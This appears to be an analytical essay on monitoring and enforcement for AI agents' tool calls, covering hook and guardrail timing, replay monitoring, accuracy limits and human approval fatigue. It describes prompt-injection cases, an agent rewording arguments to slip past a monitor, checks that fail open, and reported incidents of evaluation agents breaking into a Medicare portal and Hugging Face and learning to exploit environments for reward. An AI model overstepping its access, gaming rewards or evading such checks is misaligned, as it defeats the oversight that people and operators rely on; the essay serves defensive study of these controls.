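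AGATE checks permission separately. Permission comes either from the operator's settings or from an approval recorded by the harness, so writing "the bookkeeper approved this" in an invoice has no effect. An approval covers one exact set of arguments in one session, so if the agent changes an email's recipient after the bookkeeper has approved it, the agent needs a new approval. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and can be used three times.

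Legitimate tasks also involve copying text, which can trigger denials. The summary the bookkeeper asked for repeats suppliers' names and amounts from the invoices and goes to Alder's finance manager, who is outside the firm, so the firm would need a policy that allows this. AGATE issued denials in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five concerned legitimate reuse of text, two were false matches on file names, and one correctly applied the configured policy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

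Matching also misses text that the agent has reworded. In one test, a forged note claimed that the user had given standing permission to permanently delete a mailbox. AGATE denied a call because of where its data came from, but the agent then rewrote the arguments and reached the simulated deletion tool.

### Before, alongside or after the call

A check that runs before a tool call can stop an email from being sent. A check that runs alongside the call may finish too late, and one that runs afterwards will. A check after the call can still be useful when the call only reads data, because the harness can withhold the result before it enters the model's context.

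OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offer several of these options. Claude Code users can attach checks, called hooks, to events such as tool calls.

| Check | When it runs | What a refusal does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK input guardrail, default setting | Alongside the first agent | Ends the run, possibly after tools have run | Documents, tool results and later agents |
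| Agents SDK tool guardrail | Before or after a tool the developer defines | Skips the call, replaces the result or ends the run | Hosted tools and the built-in shell and computer tools |
| Agents SDK approval | Before the call | The tool doesn't run | Tools not marked as needing approval |
| Claude Code hook before a call | Before the call | Blocks the call | Calls outside its filter |
| Claude Code hook after a call | After the call | Gives the model feedback or changes the result | The action itself |

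OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that input guardrails run in parallel with the model by default to save time, so the model may already have used tools by the time a guardrail flags a problem. A developer can set the guardrails to finish before the model starts. Neither setting would help with the haulage email, because an input guardrail examines the user's message, and the bookkeeper's message is harmless. For checks around every custom tool call, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

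When one agent hands a conversation to another, the handoff looks to the model like a tool call, but OpenAI notes that it takes a separate path that tool guardrails do not check.

A Claude Code hook can be a script, a web service, a tool on an MCP server, a prompt to a Claude model or another agent, so it can use any of the three kinds of monitor. A script reports its verdict through its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. According to Anthropic, code 2 blocks a tool call, even if the hook also prints an approval. If the script returns code 0 and prints nothing, the call continues to Claude Code's normal permission checks.

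Exit code 1 usually signals failure on Unix systems, but a hook that returns it normally lets the call proceed. The call also generally proceeds when a hook crashes, times out or cannot start. A policy script with a mistyped path therefore blocks nothing and only produces an error notice. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to "block" for scripts and web services, which makes them fail closed. Anthropic also warns that the filter that selects which commands a hook examines is best-effort, and recommends the permission system for a hard allow or deny.

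Checks after a call can also miss later effects. In a test of AGATE's monitoring on OpenClaw, another agent harness, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and the monitor recorded no event for it.

### From verdict to consequence

If the harness only logs a "deny" for the haulage email, or alerts an operator without holding the call, the email still goes out.

The harness can also return the verdict to the agent as text, either as advice that the model may ignore or as an explanation of why the call was blocked, so that the agent can try something else. The Agents SDK does the latter when a tool guardrail rejects a call with a message. An honest agent might respond by removing the ledger and sending the query alone, but an agent under an attacker's influence can use the reason to adjust its next attempt. Mellafe Zuvic gave an attacking model ScopeGate's reasons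 over 40 rounds, and none of its 29 unauthorized attempts succeeded. An exact list withstands such feedback better than a text match, which the agent may be able to avoid by rewording.

In Yang's system, a "warn" verdict lets the action run, just as "allow" does, while "review" passes it to a person or a second policy. If the monitor breaks, it returns "review", which is safe only if the harness holds the call until the review is done.

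When a tool call needs a person's approval, the Agents SDK pauses the run before the tool executes and saves the run's state. The firm's application approves or rejects the call and then resumes the run, perhaps hours later. The application has to ask someone for that decision, but the example program in OpenAI's guide instead approves every pending call in a loop. For cybersecurity work, the same guide recommends refusing the action if a review times out or becomes unavailable. AGATE likewise denies calls that need approval when nobody is attending the run, and keeps them for an operator to review later.

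Caldwell and colleagues note that users soon accept permission requests without understanding them, as they have long done with security warnings. Half of the runs in their data had more than 38 calls. GLM-5.2 flagged 13.3% of all calls, which would mean about five interruptions in a run of 38 calls. A bookkeeper who approves the first four without finding a problem may not look closely at the attachment in the fifth.

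A blocking verdict takes effect even if nobody notices it, but developers may be able to turn the blocking off. OpenAI also publishes a separate Guardrails library, in which a violation stops execution by default. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that developers can suppress this and handle violations themselves. According to OpenAI's October 2025 documentation, the library by default treated a guardrail that failed to run as having found no violation. The documentation called this "fail-safe mode", although security engineers call it failing open. A stricter setting raised an error instead.

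### What agent frameworks do by default

Many companies build agents on a framework, a library with code that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three such projects: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. He looked for a check that runs before the tool does, uses no LLM, and refuses a call because of its argument values.

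All three limit which tools the model can use, but none has such a check by default. LangChain looks up the tool by name, generally checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Its callbacks only observe. Developers can add a human approval step, but it is off by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes it the model's arguments. If it doesn't exist, the model receives an ordinary error message, and the framework records no security event. Human approval happens only if the tool's author has built it in.

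Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and uses restricted keys. Within these limits, it forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies. A key that permits refunds therefore doesn't limit who receives them or how large they are. The audit did not cover any further checks that Stripe may perform on its servers.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed the call on a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate blocked the identical call. Because the call was fixed, this test did not measure how often a real model would make it. In his separate tests with 27 models, the injected text presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task, much as an invoice might request a ledger "to resolve the query". The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in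 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%.

He does not call these defaults vulnerabilities, since the frameworks leave authorization to the companies that use them. Leaving it to them is reasonable, because LangChain's developers cannot know who Alder's contacts are. But a bookkeeping firm that gives its agent an email tool and relies on the defaults has no check on who receives an email or what is attached.

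### Flagging and enforcing in AGATE

The effect of a monitor's verdict also depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues connected the same decision software to three harnesses. On DeepSeek Harness, AGATE could veto a call before it ran. On OpenCode, the connection they tested could only record AGATE's findings. OpenClaw can support a veto, but their measurements there used only recording. If AGATE reached "deny" for the haulage email on both DeepSeek Harness and OpenCode, only DeepSeek Harness would stop the email from going out.

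The response to a fault also varied. On DeepSeek Harness, the evaluated check refused the call if it could not reach a judgement. Another version let only explicitly allowed tools proceed. In recording mode, a fault did not stop the agent.

In 12 scenarios with business tools, such as refunds and messages, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the agent called the tool the attack targeted, with the expected recipient. The agent did so in all 12 on OpenCode, which only recorded, and in 2 on DeepSeek Harness, which enforced. One of the two was the rewritten mailbox deletion. In the other, the agent sent a message to its proper recipient, so the call doesn't show a successful attack.

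The difference between 12 and 2 may not be due to enforcement, because the two modes ran on different harnesses. The instruction that carried the scenario's content reached the agent on OpenCode but not on DeepSeek Harness, so some agents may have avoided the forbidden call because they never received the text meant to provoke it. Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the difference to enforcement. Measuring enforcement's effect would require running the same scenarios on one harness with the veto on and off.

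## Which violations can a monitor not recognise from one run?

Even if the bookkeeping firm's monitor could veto every tool call, received the complete record of the run and never misread it, it would miss some violations, because the record can look the same whether or not a violation occurred.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows only the steps so far. It has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with other data. Schneider concludes that it can enforce a policy only under three conditions:

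- The policy judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. One of Schneider's example policies bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. The bookkeeping firm could similarly bar the agent from emailing anyone outside the firm once the agent has opened Birch's ledger while working for Alder.

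A monitor cannot enforce some policies even though they meet all the conditions. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. Similarly, the firm's monitor can block an email to Alder but cannot ensure that the summary goes out by five o'clock.

Restrictions on information flow, which limit what someone can infer from a system's behaviour, cannot be checked one run at a time. Suppose the agent writes in a summary for Alder's finance manager that the haulage company's rates look high. It may have concluded this from Alder's invoices or from noticing that Birch pays less. A log would show whether the agent had opened Birch's ledger, but not whether the ledger influenced the sentence. To find out, the firm would need to know what the agent would have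 written in another run, with different rates for Birch.

Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy. For example, the rule against sending email after opening Birch's ledger blocks the remark about rates, but it also blocks every summary that uses nothing from the ledger.

Waiting longer before deciding helps only a little, because the monitor still has evidence from only one run. *Kairos* points out that a monitor that can only release or refuse an action has to decide as soon as the agent proposes it. The paper's system instead holds outgoing effects and validates them later, so it can take more of the run into account.

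### Noninterference compares two runs

Security researchers use the term noninterference for the requirement that Birch's data make no difference to what Alder sees. One part of a system is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated the requirement in 1982. Their version, as Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties*, concerns systems whose users have different security clearances. Deleting every command from high-clearance users must not change what low-clearance users observe.

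To test this, the firm could give the agent the same request about Alder twice and change only Birch's ledger in between. If the agent always produces the same output from the same input, any difference between the two summaries comes from Birch's data, even if each looks proper on its own.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. Whether a system satisfies it depends on the set of all the system's possible runs, whereas an ordinary property is a condition on each run separately. They describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the secret is 1, an output of 1 could have come from this system or from one that always outputs the secret bit.

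Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if any violation can be proved with k runs. Noninterference in a deterministic system is the standard case of 2-safety, because two runs that differ only in the secret data but produce different visible outputs prove a violation. An example with a larger k is a system that stores a secret split into k shares and must not reveal all the shares across its runs.

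Applied to the bookkeeping agent, these distinctions give different answers for different violations.

| Violation by the agent | What a monitor needs to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Emails Alder's summary to an unknown address | The tool call and Alder's contact list |
| Emails an outsider after opening Birch's ledger | The tool call and the earlier calls in the run |
| Gives Birch's haulage bill as Alder's | The summary and Alder's own records |
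| Reveals a third of a password in each of three runs | The outputs of all three runs |
| Calls Alder's rates high because Birch pays less | A second run with different data for Birch |

Clarkson and Schneider also prove that a k-safety requirement on one system becomes an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. A monitor that watches two copies of the agent can therefore check for a difference between their outputs, much as an ordinary monitor checks for a forbidden call. Replay monitoring uses this idea. The harness reruns a request with something changed and compares the results.

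*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to agents. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free but not why she is busy. If the slots it offers depend on whether a busy period is a confidential interview, the assistant leaks the reason, even though each offer contains only free slots.

A monitor that judges single runs and never raises a false alarm provably detects none of these violations. The policy requires any two runs with the same permitted information to disclose the same thing. A run taken alone always complies, because there is no other run to compare it with, so flagging it would be a false alarm. A monitor can detect violations from one run if the permitted information fully determines the required output. For instance, a firm could require the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, and a monitor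 could check that from one run.

Pandey and colleagues also used their software to construct a violation of this kind and tested nine LLM judges on it. The judges almost always approved its actions when they assessed each one separately, but flagged the violation when they received both runs. None of the six guardrail systems they surveyed compares runs.

Their proof assumes a monitor that raises no false alarms, which is a severe requirement. Caldwell and colleagues recommended LLM judges, which raised dozens of false alarms per thousand calls. A firm would probably accept some false alarms in return for catching leaks, so it matters how accurate a monitor can be when some are allowed.

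### The best possible accuracy from one run

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates a limit on a monitor's balanced accuracy in detecting leaks. A service answers one tenant's request while another tenant's private data is in the system. The monitor receives the request and the response, then approves or blocks. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean transcripts it approves. A monitor that approves everything or decides by coin toss scores 0.5.

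Let P₀ be the probabilities of the various transcripts when nothing leaks, and P₁ their probabilities when something does. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any one set of transcripts. It is 0 if clean and leaking transcripts are equally likely to take every form, and 1 if they never look alike. The limit is

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

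The proof is short. Let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. It then approves a share P₀(A) of the clean transcripts and blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of the leaks, so

balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The difference in the last brackets cannot exceed TV, because TV is the largest such difference. A monitor that decides partly at random does no better, since its score is an average of the scores of deterministic monitors. The best monitor approves exactly those transcripts that are more likely in clean operation than in a violating run.

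The limit on balanced accuracy is 0.5 when TV = 0, 0.7 when TV = 0.4, and 1 when TV = 1. TV is 0.4 if, for example, 40% of leaks contain something obviously wrong, such as a street address where an amount belongs, and the rest look just like clean transcripts. A monitor that blocks only the obvious leaks catches 40% of leaks and approves every clean transcript, so its balanced accuracy is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. Blocking some ordinary-looking transcripts as well would catch more leaks but lower balanced accuracy, because all clean transcripts look ordinary and only 60% of leaks do.

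Xu acknowledges that the inequality is a classical result. It holds for any monitor, however capable its model, but the limit it sets depends on the monitor's input. A firm can therefore raise the limit by giving the monitor more information, such as Alder's own records or a list of the files the agent opened. Extra information never lowers TV and may well increase it.

### Nine models compared with the limit

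To measure how close LLM monitors come, Xu needed transcripts with a known TV. The experiment used 40 kinds of personal information, each with a pool of four interchangeable values. For each session, a program drew two values from one pool and assigned one to the user and the other to another tenant by coin toss. The user then asked for their information, and the assistant stated the user's value in a clean session or the other tenant's value in a leak. Because the assignment was random, the stated value gave no clue as to whether a leak had occurred, and TV was 0.

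Xu raised TV by choosing a share of the leaked values to be the wrong kind of information, so the assistant might give the blood type "O+" as a delivery address. TV then equals that share.

An earlier version used handwritten values, and two leading LLMs classified all 40 kinds as not giving a leak away. But in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance without recognising a leak. Correcting this invalidated three of Xu's findings. The random assignment in the new version is a much better safeguard than checking with an LLM.

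Nine models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, then judged the sessions. With TV = 0 they scored about 50%, the best possible result. With TV = 1 they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, although every leak contained the wrong kind of information. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was in the right pool scored 100%. The program had an advantage because it contained the pools, but a model needs only general knowledge to recognise that "O+" is not an address.

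Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across seven of the models, the average at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At TV = 0, the average barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.2%. Much of the shortfall at TV = 1 therefore came from the original instruction's general wording, which only asked whether the session was safe to release. A company can easily fix that by naming the specific checks.

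A real monitor may be unable to reach 100% even when the TV is 1. In a control experiment, the leaked value was always of the right kind, but Xu's program had designated it in advance. A monitor given the designated value could have detected every leak, but general knowledge about addresses would not be enough to identify that value. The models averaged 49.8%, and the 20-line program scored 50%.

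Xu found no sign that more capable models came closer to the limit, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Most of them are also now old, so a current model might do much better than 60.9%, although it could not do better than 50% at TV = 0.

### What a second run adds

In another experiment, Xu kept TV at 0 and varied what the monitor received. Some monitors received a second run of the same request, executed after the other tenant's data had been changed. Others received the user's correct value from storage. Xu tested each kind of information with and without an explicit rule for comparing the values. For monitors that received two runs, the rule was to block if the stated value differed between them and approve if it was identical.

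| Information given to the monitor | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's correct value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Monitors given one run and the rule had to guess what happened in the second run. The guessed value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because the models repeated the value they had just received. Longer reasoning would not help, since the transcript doesn't contain the missing information. When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify a session, they gave this answer, the only correct one, in just 12.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B instead approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions.

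The 100% result came from a test with six models. It suggests that the bookkeeping firm should check the summary against Alder's records wherever it can. If the summary states a haulage bill, a simple program can compare the figure with the invoice, without an LLM or a second run. Replay is more useful where no correct answer is on record, as with the remark that the rates look high. Xu did not test remarks like that; every leak in the experiment was a single stated value.

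The sessions were also synthetic, and Xu is the paper's only author. No reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Pandey and colleagues support the general point with different methods, but they did not test Xu's figures.

Xu also tried the approach in three other settings. Two runs and the rule averaged 86.3% in 16-turn sessions with tool calls. When Xu lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven models lost up to 39 percentage points, while the others stayed level or improved. Performance on short sessions did not predict which models would fail.

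The method worked less well on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. For this test, the second run reversed that opinion. The average score was 83.9%, but GPT-4o mini, which had done very well on leaks between tenants, scored only 50%.

The most realistic test used code from a production server for language models. A real flaw in the server's cache let two tenants' requests share an entry, so one tenant could receive the other's value. The cached values were still artificial. Monitors scored 51.0% with one run, and 92.6% with two runs and the rule.

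### The cost of replay

Replay requires at least one more run for every request the firm wants to check. The firm would also need substitute data for its other clients and simulated versions of tools such as email, so that the second run does not send a second message.

A harder problem is that an LLM rarely words an answer the same way twice. If a monitor blocks on any difference, its false alarm rate is the probability that two clean runs differ, which Xu puts close to 1 for a typical LLM. Comparing only the stated value avoids this. When the assistant was free to reword its answers, monitors that compared only the value scored 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight. With two runs, a monitor misses some leaks because the other tenant's new value, drawn from the same pool of four, matches the old one a quarter of the time. A firm could avoid most of these misses by deliberately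 choosing different substitute values.

A monitor that compares only one value does not check the rest of the response. Xu tested this by adding an incidental remark that could also contain a leak.

| What the monitor compares | Leaks in the stated value detected | Leaks in the remark detected | Clean sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

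The narrow comparison missed 98.6% of the leaks in the remark. At the bookkeeping firm, a monitor that compared only the totals in two summaries would miss a change to the comment about haulage rates. A monitor that compared everything would hold up about three in four proper summaries. GPT-4o did not apply the broad rule literally, so its results fell between the two. It flagged 6% of clean sessions but detected only 40% of the leaks in the remark.

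Xu also gives a formula for this trade-off. If a monitor compares s parts of a response, and each part independently varies for innocent reasons with probability q, the false alarm rate is

1 − (1 − q)ˢ

If ten parts each vary independently 10% of the time, the chance that at least one varies is already about 65%. The firm therefore gains more by comparing parts that should not vary, such as recipients, amounts and attachments, than by comparing more of the text. An agent that fills in a fixed form would be easier to check than one that writes a letter.

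Even with a well-chosen comparison, a leak that affects the output only occasionally takes many runs to detect. If the other tenant's data shifts the output distribution by a total variation distance of ε, the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε². A shift of 0.01 could take roughly 10,000 runs for each version of Birch's ledger. A company might do that many runs once before releasing an agent, but not for every email.

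Xu adds that a system that recognises a replay as a test could behave well only during the test. It is also unknown whether an attacker who controls the other tenant's data could plant text that disrupts the comparison.

Replay is more practical for the narrower task of detecting whether injected text caused a tool call. *MELON* (2025) describes a monitor that repeats each step with the same tool results but a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. If the repeated run produces a call similar to one in the original run, the call probably came from instructions in the tool results. For example, without the bookkeeper's request, the agent has no reason to email a ledger to the haulage company unless the invoice's small print contains an instruction to do so. In the version described in *MetaPI* (2026), the monitor then drops the calls and ends the run. If the repeated run fails, the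 monitor tries again and eventually raises an error, so it fails closed.

*MELON* compares tool calls, which vary less than prose. But an instruction that takes effect only alongside the real request, such as one to attach the ledger to whatever summary the user asked for, might produce no similar call in the repeated run. The data is also the same in both runs, so comparing them cannot show whether Birch's rates influenced the remark to Alder.

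## How much gets past a monitor that only warns?

Better information, such as Alder's own records or a second run, lets a monitor recognise more violations. If the monitor can only warn, some of the violations it recognises will still go through, because the warning comes after the tool has run or because nobody acts on it. A simple formula combines these losses:

harmful calls completed = N × b × (1 − r × t × a)

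N is the number of tool calls, b is the share that are harmful, and r is the share of harmful calls that the monitor detects. Of the detected calls, t is the share for which the warning arrives before the action, and a is the share of those timely warnings that a person or the agent heeds. Because t covers only detected calls and a covers only timely warnings, the formula doesn't require the factors to be independent.

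Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agents make 1,000,000 calls a year, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of the harmful calls, half of its verdicts come in time, and staff act on 80% of the timely ones. All these numbers are invented. The share of harmful calls stopped is then r × t × a = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so 64 complete. If the harness instead holds every call until the verdict arrives and refuses any that the monitor flags, t and a are both 1, and only 10 harmful calls complete.

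| Monitor | r | t | a | Harmful calls completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, starting values | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 64 |
| Warns, with perfect detection | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60 |
| Warns, and staff heed every timely warning | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 55 |
| Warns before every call | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 28 |
| Blocks | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Perfect detection helps least here, saving only four calls. A firm that reads its alerts the next morning would gain almost nothing from it, because t would be close to zero.

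The figure for blocking is optimistic if a blocked agent tries again, although a monitor will probably judge two similar calls alike.

### The harmful share and the detection rate

The value of b depends heavily on what counts as harmful. In the October 2026 version of his paper, Leong scores the same 14,294 trials in three ways. Each trial put a forged deletion order into an agent's memory. Averaged over 29 model endpoints, agents issued a delete call naming the protected directory in 1.21% of trials. The figure rises to 12.9% if calls naming a folder above that directory also count, and to 20.2% if any delete call counts. Leong fixed the narrowest rule before collecting the data and chose the middle one afterwards, although deleting a folder above the directory would presumably destroy the protected files too.

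The success rate of attacks also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents. With approval checks switched off, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the latest Claude models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and the attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model. The percentages are shares of attacks, so to estimate how often attacks would succeed in its own use, a firm would have to multiply them by how often its agents encounter one.

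A detection rate of 0.9 is close to what good monitors achieve in published tests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks tool calls in place of the user and blocks risky ones. The safety company Apollo Research tested it by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some violations leave no trace in a single run, which limits the detection rate r however good the monitor is.

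### False alarms

Suppose the firm's monitor also flags 1% of harmless calls. It then raises about 10,000 false alerts a year alongside the 90 true ones. If f is the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f) = 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

That is one alert in 112. If each alert takes a minute to check, staff would spend 168 hours finding the 90 real ones.

For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate f would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless calls. GLM-5.2, the judge that Caldwell and colleagues recommended on cost, had a rate of about 7%. Their tasks were designed to tempt agents past a limit, so ordinary bookkeeping might produce fewer false alarms, but the rate would have to fall by a factor of roughly 800.

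The starting values keep a at 0.8 whatever the number of false alerts, which is probably too generous.

### Verdicts that come too late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent had been tasked with researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a way to make the Medicare server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

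| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

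The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* dates the access to 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States. OpenAI learned of it in August, while reviewing past runs after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Information Age, that review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI had presumably had the evidence in its records since June, but by August it was too late to stop calls the agent had made eight weeks earlier.

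Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems also failed to detect the break-in, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why.

The agent was running in an internal evaluation, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The incident therefore shows how late a verdict can come, but not how often verdicts come that late when companies use agents to serve customers.

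OpenAI has since made its monitoring faster. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unintended way. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but the monitoring did not prevent the hack.

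A late alert can still limit the damage. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each call separately. If an agent needs ten calls to copy Birch's books and somebody stops it after the third, it can't make the other seven. Early alerts might have helped at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

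Missed violations can also make later ones more likely if a company trains its model on the runs that contain them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some received positive rewards for doing so, which OpenAI says can reinforce the behaviour. This raises b in the formula. The bookkeeping firm doesn't train its own model, so this effect would reach it only through its supplier.

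Lateness also matters less when someone can undo the action. In July 2026 guidance, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations to make sure they can review and, where necessary, reverse agents' actions. The guidance lists alerts alongside ways to interrupt or halt an agent. The bookkeeping firm can correct a wrong ledger entry the next day, but it cannot recall Alder's ledger once the haulage company has it.

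Pausing the agent removes the delay without making the monitor's verdict final. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI monitor that can pause a long-running session, after which the user reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. For everything after the pause, t is close to 1, and the outcome depends on the user.

### When a model doubts an order and follows it

When a check on a web page or file finds what looks like an injected instruction, Claude Code adds a warning to the agent's context. The warning is only advisory, so the model may ignore it.

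Leong provides some indirect evidence by testing how often models act against doubts they have expressed. He gave ten models a record in memory containing an order to delete files and a false claim of authority. He also instructed each model to analyse the record first. He used two versions of this instruction and ran 150 trials per model with each, which produced 3,000 responses. Two LLM judges decided whether each response treated the claim of authority as fabricated or untrustworthy.

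| Response | Number | Issued the delete call |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges found doubt | 2,508 | 25 (1%) |
| Not flagged by both judges | 492 | 484 (98%) |

The model stated doubt alongside only 25 of the 509 delete calls. In most of the others, it had apparently failed to detect a problem. Taken at face value, the 1% would put *a* at 0.99, well above the invented 0.8.

All 25 cases behind that average came from two of the ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the call in 18 of the 110 responses where it expressed doubt under one version of the instruction, and GPT-4.1 nano did so in 7 of 18 under the other. Many of the responses were identical, and Leong counts only 12 distinct ones. A third LLM judge read the Gemini responses as stating that the record was forged, and the GPT-4.1 nano responses as stating only that it could not be verified.

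The wording of the instruction had a large effect. With the shorter version, GPT-4.1 mini expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and issued 6 delete calls. The longer version listed more things to check but ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request. With that version, the model never expressed doubt and issued the delete call every time.

Asking an agent to be suspicious also produces false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the delete call in this test, but it expressed doubt about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials. If an agent doubts harmless and forged records alike, its doubts give the operator little help in identifying the forged ones.

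An earlier version of the paper suggested a much worse failure. A keyword search appeared to show GPT-4.1 mini recognising the forgery in 98.7% of trials and issuing the call in 99.3%. Leong has withdrawn that reading. When he repeated the experiment and kept the full responses, he found that nearly all the keyword matches came from denials, such as "no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim".

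The system prompt in these trials did not forbid deletion, so a model that went ahead was not breaking a rule set by its operator. The doubts also came from the model itself, and a warning from a separate monitor might have a stronger or weaker effect.

### What people approve

Many companies rely on a person to heed the warning. Claude Code, for example, used to ask users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

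Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the prompts concern safe, routine commands, and a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how much attention users pay. A better test would check whether people notice a dangerous command among the routine ones.

Anthropic tested permission prompts on 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

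Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. At the bookkeeping firm, where only one alert in 112 is real, staff would on average see more than 50 prompts before the first real one.

These prompts came before the action, so t was 1. They did not mark the dangerous command as suspicious, so the testers had to both notice the danger and act on it, and 13.6% corresponds to r × a in the formula. At that rate, 86 of the firm's 100 harmful calls would complete, compared with 11 if the classifier blocked calls. A prompt that appeared only for suspicious calls and explained the suspicion might stop considerably more harmful calls.

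There are other reasons not to apply 13.6% directly to bookkeepers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or clients of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default.

Anthropic's data from real use points the same way, but is harder to interpret. It covers sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

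People also switch the prompts off, and then the check catches nothing, however high its detection rate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

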